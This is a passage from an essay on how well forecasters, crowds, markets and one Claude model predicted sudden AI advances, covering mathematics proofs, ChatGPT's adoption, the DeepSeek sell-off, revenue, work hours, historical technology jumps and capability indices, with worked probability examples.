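Suppose, for example, that 100 people enter dates in July, spread evenly from 2030 to 2060, with a median of 2045. By November, 40 of them have studied the news and moved their dates, which are now spread evenly from 2027 to 2035. The other 60 have left their dates unchanged, still spread evenly over the old range. The median of all 100 is now 2035, while the median of the 40 who updated is 2031.

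So the November forecast is weak evidence of what well-informed people believed that week. Mowshowitz guesses that they really expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035 but still far from 2026. None of the 40 attentive forecasters in the example named 2026 either. Stale entries can explain part of the miss, but probably not most of it.

A small crowd makes the problem worse. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) asks when an AI will settle a Millennium problem on its own and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. Saved copies of the page give three readings:

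| Date of copy | Forecasters | Median date | Chance before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 14 | December 2033 | 39% |
| July 2025 | 16 | July 2036 | 28% |
| June 2026 | 17 | December 2035 | 27% |

Between the first copy and the last, AI systems reached Olympiad gold and disproved the unit distance conjecture, yet the forecast chance of a solution before 2030 fell by a third. A few people may have become more doubtful. The fall could also come from new forecasters, because their number rose by only three in 17 months and, in a group this small, two or three new sceptics could move the median by years without anyone else changing their mind.

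One remedy is to use only forecasts entered after the latest important news, but a question with 17 forecasters might have no such forecasts.

### Claude's forecast of 0.05%

A version of Claude gave the lowest estimate. In a screenshot posted by the forecaster Peter Wildeford and reproduced by Mowshowitz, it gave an effort to prove the Riemann hypothesis a 0.05% chance of succeeding within 40 days and called any figure above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

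Claude's estimate was very low even for someone who knew nothing about the proof. The Metaculus median date of 2035 means a 50% chance of a proof within about nine years. If the chance is the same every day, this gives 0.84% for a 40-day window, or 17 times Claude's figure. The comparison is rough because the Metaculus question covered a proof by anyone, while Claude was judging one particular effort. It still suggests that Claude's upper limit of 0.5% had little justification. A 40-day window was also not absurdly short, since Alpöge's timeline covers 41 days.

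Claude later named several mistakes. The biggest was that it hadn't treated the question itself as evidence. People seldom ask for the chance that a 167-year-old problem will be solved within 40 days, and they're more likely to ask when something has happened. If the 40 days ended with the year, they began on 21 November, the day after Alpöge's announcement.

Bayes' rule shows how much the question should have changed the forecast:

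odds after the question = odds before × P(question | proof) / P(question | no proof)

Here "proof" means that a proof has just appeared or is about to appear. Suppose that one conversation in a million includes a question like this in an ordinary week, and 100 in a million do in a week with news of a proof. The ratio is then 100, which raises Claude's 0.05%, or odds of 1 to 1,999, to odds of 100 to 1,999, a probability of 4.8%.

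| How much more often people ask when there is a proof | Starting from 0.05% | Starting from 0.84% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.5% | 7.8% |
| 100 times | 4.8% | 46% |
| 1,000 times | 33% | 89% |

With a ratio of 100, the question should shift the odds more than the choice between the two starting points, which differ by a factor of 17. But a forecaster who starts from 0.05% and applies the full ratio still ends up below 5%, so both mistakes mattered. Claude gave its diagnosis after learning the answer, when a plausible explanation is easy to produce, so the diagnosis is useful advice but weak evidence of what went wrong inside the model.

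The ratio depends on who is asking. It is close to 1 for someone who tests every new model with the same question about Riemann, because they would have asked it anyway. It is different for a journalist on deadline who wants a number for the next 40 days. In forecasting tournaments, organisers often take their questions from the news, and the best way to judge how informative a question is there is to check how often similar questions have ended in a yes.

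Screenshots are also a biased sample, because people who asked a chatbot about the Riemann hypothesis in earlier years and got a sensible low number had no reason to post it.

### A rumour that helped to cause the event

OpenAI used this sort of evidence in September. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on problems related to Navier–Stokes for almost a year and made a breakthrough on 15 August. On 1 September OpenAI heard rumours that someone had resolved two Millennium problems. Because of these rumours and a sharp improvement in its internal model, the company set agents to work on all the open Millennium problems. The agents solved Navier–Stokes about 88 hours later, according to OpenAI's account in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

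The rumour gave OpenAI reason to think a solution was within reach, and the solution came sooner because OpenAI acted on it. Most public forecasters had not heard the rumour and did not know about the new model. Even if they had known about both, they would have had only about a week's warning.

Buckmaster disputes how independent the result was. He and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and he asked whether the company had trained its model on them. OpenAI told him that the model didn't look up user data, but he says it didn't answer his question about training. If the drafts helped, the September proof is weaker evidence of what the model could do unaided, and forecasters should have drawn weaker conclusions from it about other problems.

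### People who did expect it

Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted AI's advance in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed it as "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but one correct bold forecast is weak evidence of skill.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had better access to evidence. At the start of 2025 he said that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, and later press reports suggested that the problem was Navier–Stokes. Another company's AI model solved it about 20 months after his statement, close to the date he had suggested.

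Mayland put the chance of a solution by 2030 at 40%, twice the panel's median, and gave the most weight to Hassabis's remark. He asked whether Hassabis had inside knowledge or was promoting his company. Other forecasters could use the same approach, which makes it more valuable than a hunch, but they would need to know how often such statements come true. Todd's review of the past 18 months suggests that AI leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. But progress was fast in that period, so forecasters can't use the review to distinguish inside knowledge from habitual optimism.

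The Metaculus crowd partly anticipated this. In November 2025, on a question that isinlor (2020) wrote, it gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem to be solved. Many forecasters took seriously the possibility that AI would be the solver, and their larger error was about how soon anyone would solve one.

### The market on P versus NP

P versus NP, another Millennium problem, is the question of whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. In the week after the Riemann announcement, the price of a contract on someone resolving it before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%, which multiplied the odds by at least 19.

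Traders were reacting to more than the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP that week. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) describes it as a problem that computer scientists had long regarded as a warm-up for P versus NP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who has spent years correcting exaggerated claims about quantum computing, wrote that the week felt much as he had always imagined the start of an AI singularity, the point at which AI improves itself faster than people can follow.

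Mowshowitz calls the rise an overreaction, though he thinks the old price of 5% was too low and has no strong opinion on the new one. He considers the 16% price for a verified solution within 37 days too high, and the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 too low.

The prices for the two nearest dates are inconsistent with a constant rate. At such a rate, a 16% chance of a solution within 37 days implies an 85% chance before 2028, while a 50% chance before 2028 implies only 6% within the first 37 days. Traders may have suspected that a company already had a proof and was about to release it. The writer Patrick McKenzie, who drew attention to the price, said he wasn't betting, partly because the buyers might have a better "whisper network" than he did. Or people may simply have been willing to pay that much for an exciting long shot.

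How far one surprise should move a forecast depends on what else could explain it. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that sceptics could put earlier successes down to AI picking off famous problems that happened to suit it. That explanation is harder to believe for Riemann, because people had named it in advance. Suppose a forecaster is torn between two views:

- AI can solve some famous problems but not most, and P versus NP has a 1% chance of falling before 2028.
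- AI can now solve almost any problem of this kind if people put enough effort into it, and the chance is 40%.

If she gives the second view a 10% weight, her forecast is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40%, or 4.9%, close to the old market price. Suppose that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 and the proof of VP ≠ VNP were each ten times as likely under the second view as under the first.

| Evidence she has counted | Weight on the second view | Chance of P versus NP before 2028 |
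|---|---|---|
| Neither proof | 10% | 5% |
| Riemann | 53% | 22% |
| Riemann and VP ≠ VNP | 92% | 37% |

The Riemann proof alone more than quadruples her forecast, so a big move after one surprise can be reasonable. However many surprises she counts in this way, her forecast can't exceed 40%, the probability implied by the more optimistic view. To reach 50%, she would need a reason to think that P versus NP itself is closer to being solved, such as a rumour or a method from the VP ≠ VNP proof that carries over. The second factor of ten is also generous, since the same advances in AI probably led to both proofs.

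She could also have raised her estimate earlier. If she had treated Navier–Stokes and the October results together as one factor of ten, her estimate would have been 22% before Alpöge's announcement and 37% after Riemann. Much of the market's jump may therefore have come from traders reacting late to two-month-old evidence, which fits Mowshowitz's complaint about the old price.

Forecasters also have to choose which beliefs to update. Häggström cites the suggestion that a problem solved sooner than expected may just have been easier than expected. That would be a reason to change one's mind about Riemann but not about P versus NP. Nate Soares, another AI safety writer, accepts the point but replies that much more efficient AI algorithms may then also be easier to find than expected. Williams is more cautious about going beyond mathematics and coding, and can imagine AI models that solve the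 hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. A forecaster can account for this with the same arithmetic. A proof of Riemann might be ten times as likely if AI is about to solve most famous problems in mathematics, but perhaps only twice as likely if it is about to become good at planning weddings. A factor of two raises a 10% forecast to just 18%.

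## Sudden shifts in the use and value of AI

Most AI abilities matter little to the economy until people use them. Use depends on price, habit and publicity as well as on what a system can do, so it needs its own forecasts. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, point out that debates about AI often treat what it can do and how widely it is used as one question. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 60% chance of being able to do most bookkeeping by 2030 and, if it can, a 20% chance that most firms will use it for bookkeeping by then. Her forecast of wide use is 60% × 20%, or 12%, and it is low mainly because she doubts that firms will adopt the technology by then.

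A deployment shift is a sudden change in how widely people use AI, how much it earns or how highly markets value it. It can happen long after AI gains the ability that makes it possible, or with hardly any new ability.

### ChatGPT's first weeks

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The day before, its president, Greg Brockman, told staff to expect no "more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023). Some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to The Atlantic, as quoted by Willison (2023). ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

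The investment bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, about two months after its launch. TikTok took nine months to reach that number, and Instagram took about two and a half years. Even someone who knew in advance that ChatGPT would become one of the most successful apps ever would probably have underestimated how quickly it would gain users.

ChatGPT was a small technical step. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), members of the team explain that they adapted a GPT-3.5 language model, added some conversational training data and adjusted the training process. Software developers had already been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, said that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference in raw ability, but that ChatGPT was more accessible and easier to use. Even a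 perfect forecast of benchmark scores would therefore not have predicted the sudden rise in use.

The team had reasons to expect little interest. Earlier general-purpose chatbots had failed to catch on, and a week before the launch Meta had withdrawn its own bot, Galactica, because it produced false information. The team also assumed that more capable models would attract more use. Business Insider reported that Brockman later wrote that they had expected the real excitement to come with GPT-4, a stronger model.

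Word of mouth makes it hard to predict how many people will use a product, even for those who know the product well. Suppose 10,000 people try a new chatbot in its first week, and every ten new users persuade nine others to try it the week after. The total number of users never passes 100,000, but if every ten persuade eleven, it passes 14 million within a year. Developers can't reliably distinguish between these two rates with a small private test, and the difference may depend on whether people enjoy posting screenshots.

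It is unclear whether any public forecasting question covered ChatGPT's launch. The staff's bets are the nearest thing to a forecasting record, but each was a single guess, so they don't show how likely anyone thought it was that ChatGPT would reach a million users. Someone could have written a usable question without knowing about ChatGPT, such as whether any AI chatbot would have 100 million monthly users by the end of 2023.

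### The DeepSeek sell-off

On 27 January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. Its shares fell by almost 17%. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) attributes the fall to a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that made investors doubt that AI companies needed to spend so much on chips and data centres.

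Much of the relevant information was already public. In December, DeepSeek had released a free language model that it said took only two months to train, according to GizChina's *NVIDIA Loses $600 Billion as US Reacts to DeepSeek’s Rise*. Fortune had covered the company the week before the crash, as Nusca (2025) noted the morning after. Some of the news was more recent, since the excitement that weekend was about a newer model, R1. But the most visible change was in how much attention DeepSeek received. R1 went viral the day before the sell-off, and DeepSeek briefly topped Apple's App Store, according to The Frontier's *DeepSeek Day* (2025).

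An app's ranking can set off a sale of chip shares because each investor cares what the others will do, even though the ranking is almost no evidence of how many chips it takes to train a model. A fund manager who read DeepSeek's claims in December and believed them might have kept her Nvidia shares if she thought other investors would ignore the claims. Once all investors were following the same story, she had reason to expect the others to sell, and so to try to sell before them. A simpler explanation is that many investors hadn't heard of DeepSeek until that weekend. Either way, attention is the most likely trigger, though this doesn't show that the fall was an overreaction.

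A share price is a kind of forecast, so a modest change of opinion can move it a long way. Suppose Nvidia's shares are worth $150 if demand for its chips holds up and $50 if cheap models undercut that demand. The price before the fall, about $142, then implies an 8% chance of the bad outcome, and the price after it, about $118, implies 32%. The shares could therefore fall this far while investors still thought demand would probably hold up.

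Forecasting the day would have been close to impossible, because if most investors had known on Friday that the price would collapse on Monday, they would have sold on Friday. The shares had not had a worse day since March 2020, so falls of this size had happened about once every five years, which suggests a chance of roughly 0.4% in any one week. Someone who followed DeepSeek closely could reasonably have given a higher probability.

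Investors were also unsure whether the news meant that spending on AI would rise or fall. A 90% drop in the cost of an AI task reduces total spending only if people run fewer than ten times as many tasks as before.

### Forecasts of AI companies' revenue

Spending on AI has grown faster than almost anyone predicted. The table uses annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

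| Forecast | Companies and date | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, median | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | Largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The survey's respondents came close on most benchmarks, so their error on revenue stands out. Part of the error came from the survey itself, which gave the companies' current revenue as $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI that was several months old. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure. Applying the same multiple to Epoch AI's figure gives $21.8 billion, which would have closed about 40% of the gap between the forecast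 and actual revenue. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose 4.8-fold in a year.

Metaculus asked the same question in *the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported annualized revenues* (2024), and let forecasters revise their answers during 2025. The estimate was later $29.8 billion, based on just 13 forecasters, who by then could see most of the growth in the news.

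The other two forecasts in the table also come from Todd, but the result is easier to confirm. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. The superforecasters' figure of $90 billion meant that revenue would triple over the year. That was a fairly bold forecast, since technology companies with over $1 billion in revenue very rarely even double it in a year. But the two companies' combined revenue had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, so another tripling would have been a slowdown. We can't tell whether the superforecasters thought $100 billion was unlikely or merely above the middle of their range, because we don't know how widely their answers varied.

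The revenue figures are also less reliable than they look because the companies count sales made through cloud companies differently. Anthropic counts the full price the customer pays, while OpenAI counts only its own share. About $65 billion of the August total was Anthropic's. Counting Anthropic's sales OpenAI's way would have to remove more than $15 billion, or 23%, to bring the total below $90 billion.

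You and Bye suggest that coding agents, AI systems that write and change software by themselves, became good enough in late 2025 to set off the latest surge. They compare it with ChatGPT, which raised OpenAI's revenue from $28 million in 2022 to an annualised $1 billion in 2023, before growth slowed to threefold. A similar slowdown could leave some recent forecasts too high. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 is $225 billion. The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic last doubled in about four months, and another doubling by December would bring it to $210 billion.

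### How much work people do with AI

Forecasters of AI use at work seem at first to have made the same mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected generative AI to assist with 4% of US work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030*, a prediction-market question based on the panel's survey. Todd reports that the actual share was 5.7% at the end of 2025.

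However, the panel's survey gave the share in late 2024 as 2%, and Murphy and colleagues explain that a later version of the underlying study raised this to 4.1%. The experts had predicted that the share would double, but it rose by only 39%, from 4.1% to 5.7%. They overestimated the growth rate even though their forecast was too low. If they had seen the revised number and still predicted a doubling, their forecast would have been 8.2%, which is too high.

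Even the revised starting point of 4.1% is uncertain, because it is the middle of a range from 1.6% to 6.6%. That range is about three times as wide as the gap between the forecast and the result.

The same series reached 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work*. If it keeps adding the same number of points each quarter, it will reach about 8% by the end of 2027, as the panel expected, but only 12% by the end of 2030. If it keeps growing by the same percentage each quarter, it will reach about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. It is not yet clear from the data which path the series is on, so the 2030 forecast remains open.

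A forecaster also has to check how a question defines "adoption". TechInformed describes a Federal Reserve note that compares three surveys from around the end of 2025. About 18% of US firms used AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. A question on whether adoption would pass 50% could have resolved yes or no, depending on which survey it used.

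The share of work hours assisted by AI grew by about a tenth between the end of 2025 and the spring of 2026, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue more than tripled by August. The revenue is worldwide and the hours are American, but that explains little of the difference. More likely, existing users are paying for much more AI. A programmer who supervises ten coding agents uses far more AI than a colleague who asks a chatbot for advice, but both might report the same number of assisted hours.

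### GDP and employment

Most forecasters expected AI to have little visible effect on GDP or total employment by now, and Todd's review finds that they were right. Economists expect the effect to stay small for some time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, along with AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public, between October 2025 and February 2026. The average economist saw a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, yet the median forecast for US growth was 2.5% a year, only about half a percentage point above the usual official and private forecasts.

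The economists gave a 14% chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. They expected growth of 3.5% a year in that case. As with recessions, a single growth forecast hides most of the scenario's effect. If the medians are treated as averages, ruling the scenario out would lower the overall forecast only from 2.5% to about 2.3%. But the difference in growth compounds, and the economy would be 25% larger by 2050 at the 3.5% rate.

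Economists disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Their 80% range for economic growth in 2050, assuming rapid AI progress, was 1% to 7%. Better forecasts of benchmark scores would do little to narrow that range.

The record to late 2026 is weak evidence for the sceptics. Suppose one forecaster thinks AI will transform the economy in the 2030s and gives a 90% chance of no visible effect by the end of 2026, while a sceptic gives 98%. Seeing no effect would favour the sceptic by a factor of only 1.09 (98/90).

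Total employment can also stay flat while it falls for particular groups. Karger and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that found a 13% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar fall among young workers but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted AI, so the cause is still disputed.

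### What slows a shift down

GDP forecasts were easier partly because AI revenue is small compared with the world economy. Annual revenue of $100 billion is about a thousandth of world GDP, so a forecaster could be wrong about AI revenue by a factor of two with little effect on their GDP forecast.

The other reason is that businesses change slowly. A hospital that wants AI to write its patient records may first have to satisfy a regulator, retrain its staff and wait for an old software contract to end. Economists in the survey pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, and the years it takes to build power stations and data centres.

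Large data centres take a long time to build, so forecasters can count those already under construction. The world's largest data centres had a capacity of 36 gigawatts in 2024. For 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 83 gigawatts from the public, 86 from superforecasters and 92 from experts, all within the International Energy Agency's projected range of 62 to 108. These forecasts could all be wrong, but construction is too slow for capacity to jump suddenly.

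ChatGPT faced few of these obstacles. It was free and ran in a web browser, and people could try it at home without an employer's permission. Share trading faces even fewer, which is why Nvidia's value could change so much in a day. Coding agents fall in between. Companies have to pay for them, but can start using them online and expand that use without buying machines, so revenue from coding agents can rise much faster than employment falls.

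Little limits how fast a free chatbot or public worry about AI can spread, so either can grow suddenly, but sudden growth isn't necessarily likely. Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts the result at about 0.6%. Most free chatbots before ChatGPT also failed to become popular. OpenAI's staff could sensibly have kept a median guess of 50,000 users in the first week while giving a 5% chance of reaching a million.

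## Does AI capability jump, or cross thresholds on a steady trend?

ChatGPT became popular suddenly without a jump in ability. AI's abilities can also seem to rise suddenly, and three kinds of change can create that impression.

Suppose an index of AI capability stands at 100 and has been rising by 10 points a year. A system needs 150 points to do a small firm's accounts without help.

| What happens | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 5 | Can do the accounts from |
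|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | 110 | 120 | 150 | Year 5 |
| The level jumps by 20 points in year 1 | 130 | 140 | 170 | Year 3 |
| The slope doubles to 20 points a year | 120 | 140 | 200 | Midway through year 3 |

In the first row the index keeps to its usual trend, yet in year 5 the firm finds that software can suddenly do its accounts. This is a threshold event, a yes-or-no milestone that can arrive suddenly even when the underlying quantity changes steadily. The other two rows show a jump and a faster trend. Both reach 140 in year 2, so a forecaster who looked only at that year's figure couldn't tell them apart, but by year 5 they differ by 30 points.

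Each kind of change calls for a different forecast. Extending a trend never predicts a jump in level, so a forecaster has to estimate how often comparable trends have jumped, and by how much. If the slope has changed, a forecast at the old rate gets worse every year, so noticing the change early matters most. For a threshold event, the trend is a good guide, and the main difficulty is locating the threshold.

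### How steady progress can produce a sudden success

Thresholds are less sharp when AI systems attempt the same problem many times. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose one attempt at a famous problem has a one in a million chance of success, that this chance rises tenfold a year, and that researchers make 10,000 attempts a year. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

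1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

where p is the chance per attempt and N is the number of attempts.

| Year | Chance per attempt | Chance of a solution that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 4 | 1 in 1,000 | nearly 100% |

The chance of success per attempt grows at the same rate throughout, but the chance of solving the problem in a given year rises from almost zero to almost 100% in three years. If the chance per attempt tripled each year instead, the yearly chance would be 1%, 3%, 9% and 24% in the first four years and would not pass 90% until year 6.

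A forecaster who looks only at past failures will miss this. Suppose that by the end of year 2 people have tried for ten years without success. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for such cases, gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n failures in a row, which here is 1/12, or 8%. The true chance in year 3 is 63%. The ten failures were also little evidence that the problem was out of reach. If the chance per attempt had been rising tenfold a year all along, with 10,000 attempts each year, ten failed years in a row would happen 89% of the time.

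She needs to know the chance of success per attempt instead, and she can't measure it directly while it is tiny. If it were one in 100,000, she would need about 300,000 attempts to be 95% sure of seeing one success. But she can test the same systems on easier problems of the same kind. If they solve 0.1% of those one year and 1% the next, their success rate is growing tenfold a year. She then has to judge how much harder the famous problem is. If she misjudges this by a factor of ten, her forecast moves by only one year.

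She also needs to know how many attempts people will make. Making 100,000 attempts in year 1 instead of 10,000 would raise the chance of a solution from 1% to 10% without any improvement in AI. A company that sets thousands of agents on a problem, as OpenAI did in September 2026, can therefore cause what looks to outsiders like a jump in ability.

The model's weakest assumption is that attempts are independent. If they all lack the same idea, they will all fail. If there is a 50% chance of this, the figure for year 3 falls from 63% to 32%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 50%. Steady progress could therefore explain a success like the Riemann proof, but we can't infer from the success alone that progress was steady.

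### Jumps in past technologies

Older technologies give a rough base rate for jumps. AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs. It called a jump large if it equaled at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new result broke from it. Fifteen trends had a large jump, and 12 of those had one that was also robust.

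*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that caused the large, robust jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the giant steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a superconductor from 1987.

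Four of the ten concern speed across the Atlantic, and at least two of those were threshold events. In 1903 the first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, close to the speed of the fastest liners, but it couldn't cross an ocean. Planes then steadily gained speed and range. The first one to cross the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so the record jumped even though planes had improved gradually.

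The missile was a similar case. It coasts for most of its flight, so it can cross the Atlantic only if it starts coasting at roughly 7,000 knots, far above the speed of any plane in the 1950s. Grace argues that someone watching rocket speeds could plausibly have forecast the jump.

Nuclear weapons are harder to explain this way. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, because they used a source of energy that physicists had only recently discovered. Forecasters would have had no warning from a chart of earlier explosives, but they might have had some from following nuclear physics.

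Trends in a single product feature, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for the other trends. Measures closer to a technology's overall performance were smoother. If AI is similar, individual benchmarks should jump more often than a broad index of ability.

Jumps also tended to come with faster growth. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 a change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any material superconducts had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, but rose by 5.7 degrees a year after the 1987 discovery. Grace calls the overall pattern a quick observation that needs checking, but it is a reason not to assume that progress will return to its old rate after a jump.

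On average, each trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps a year. At that rate, someone who followed 20 separate trends for five years would have about a 10% chance of seeing one. The rate is probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that it thought might contain jumps. It describes its results as a loose upper bound. But the rate could be too low for a fast-moving modern field, because the average also covers long stretches of early history with poor data, and most of the jumps came after 1800.

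Measuring jumps in years of progress creates a bigger problem for AI. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, a century of progress would be 171 doublings, far more than any test could measure. Scores out of 100 also have a ceiling, so if they rise by five points a year, no jump can equal more than 20 years of progress.

Whether a rise counts as a jump also depends heavily on the earlier rate of progress, which is hard to pin down for a new benchmark. The MATH record had barely moved for a year when it rose from 7% to 50.3% in 2022. That rise could equal centuries of progress at the old rate, but it equals six or seven years at the rate forecasters had expected for that year. AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in its two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, though in AI a jump of one or two years would already matter. The chess ratings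 were so smooth that a program four years ahead of the trend stood out.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about jumps in language models' capabilities since 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In arithmetic, for instance, accuracy stayed near zero as models grew and then rose sharply, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

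Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had created many of these jumps. Some tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer. If an answer takes ten steps and a model has the same chance *p* of getting each one right, its chance of getting the whole answer right is *p*¹⁰.

| Each step right | Whole answer right |
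|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 100% | 100% |

The left column increases steadily, while the right one stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to scores that gave partial credit, many sudden improvements became gradual.

The sudden change is still real for someone who needs the whole answer to be correct. A model that gets 70% of the steps right is almost useless to her, while one that gets 99% right gives her a correct answer nine times out of ten. But a forecaster using partial credit could have seen the change coming, because partial credit measures the share of correct steps, which rises steadily.

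Smoother scores don't remove every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks, models did no better than chance until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even with scores that gave partial credit.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, judge that particular abilities can emerge unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily. They give the example of models becoming much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. They also report that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are and can't yet tell whether newer methods will make them easier to forecast. The improvement in addition came from a change in how people used the models, so a forecaster who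 tracked only model size would have missed it however she scored the answers.

### What combined measures show

Individual benchmarks are poor guides to long trends because models soon score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 38 benchmarks on a single scale by assuming that

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The researchers fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models. The fitted equation lets them compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as scores from enough other models link the benchmarks.

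Epoch AI uses the method for its Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on the index and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the change was real. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data on four measures, then checked how well each predicted the following six months. On the index, METR's time horizon and a combined maths score, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models (which write out intermediate steps before they answer) and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

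The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that AI companies have not focused on in recent training. The measure also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change. The three measures that showed acceleration concentrate on maths and programming, where computers can check answers and companies can use the results for training. Progress in other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much.

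The first reasoning models were only a small jump in capability. Epoch AI gives a score of 136.6 to o1-mini, one of those models, which OpenAI released in September 2024. The best score three months earlier was 130. Other models have since improved by 6 points a year. At that rate the gain would have taken 1.1 years, so it came about ten months early. AI Impacts counted only jumps of ten years or more. The faster improvement that followed the jump has mattered more. The best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year, and the extra 8 points each year are more than the initial jump.

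GPT-4 may have been a larger jump in level. It scored 126 in March 2023 and led the index for about a year, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A version of OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo, released three months after GPT-4, scored only 113. However, GPT-4's true score could plausibly be from 121 to 130, and estimates for pre-2023 models are even less certain.

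Oddly, the faster trend seems to begin in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. The way the date was estimated could explain this, because the fitted line could change slope but not jump to a new level. If the level and the slope both rose in September, such a line would tend to steepen earlier to reach the new level in time.

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how quickly their method would detect an acceleration. When the slope doubled, the method usually took two or three months to detect it. When the slope stayed the same, the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. If a doubling had a 10% chance beforehand and the method always detected it, an alarm would raise that chance to only 23%. In the real data, the slope rose 1.95-fold, just short of the twofold threshold the researchers had set.

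### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret than an index. To estimate it, METR gives AI systems 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, and fits

chance of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

where t is the time the task takes a human expert, h is the system's 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

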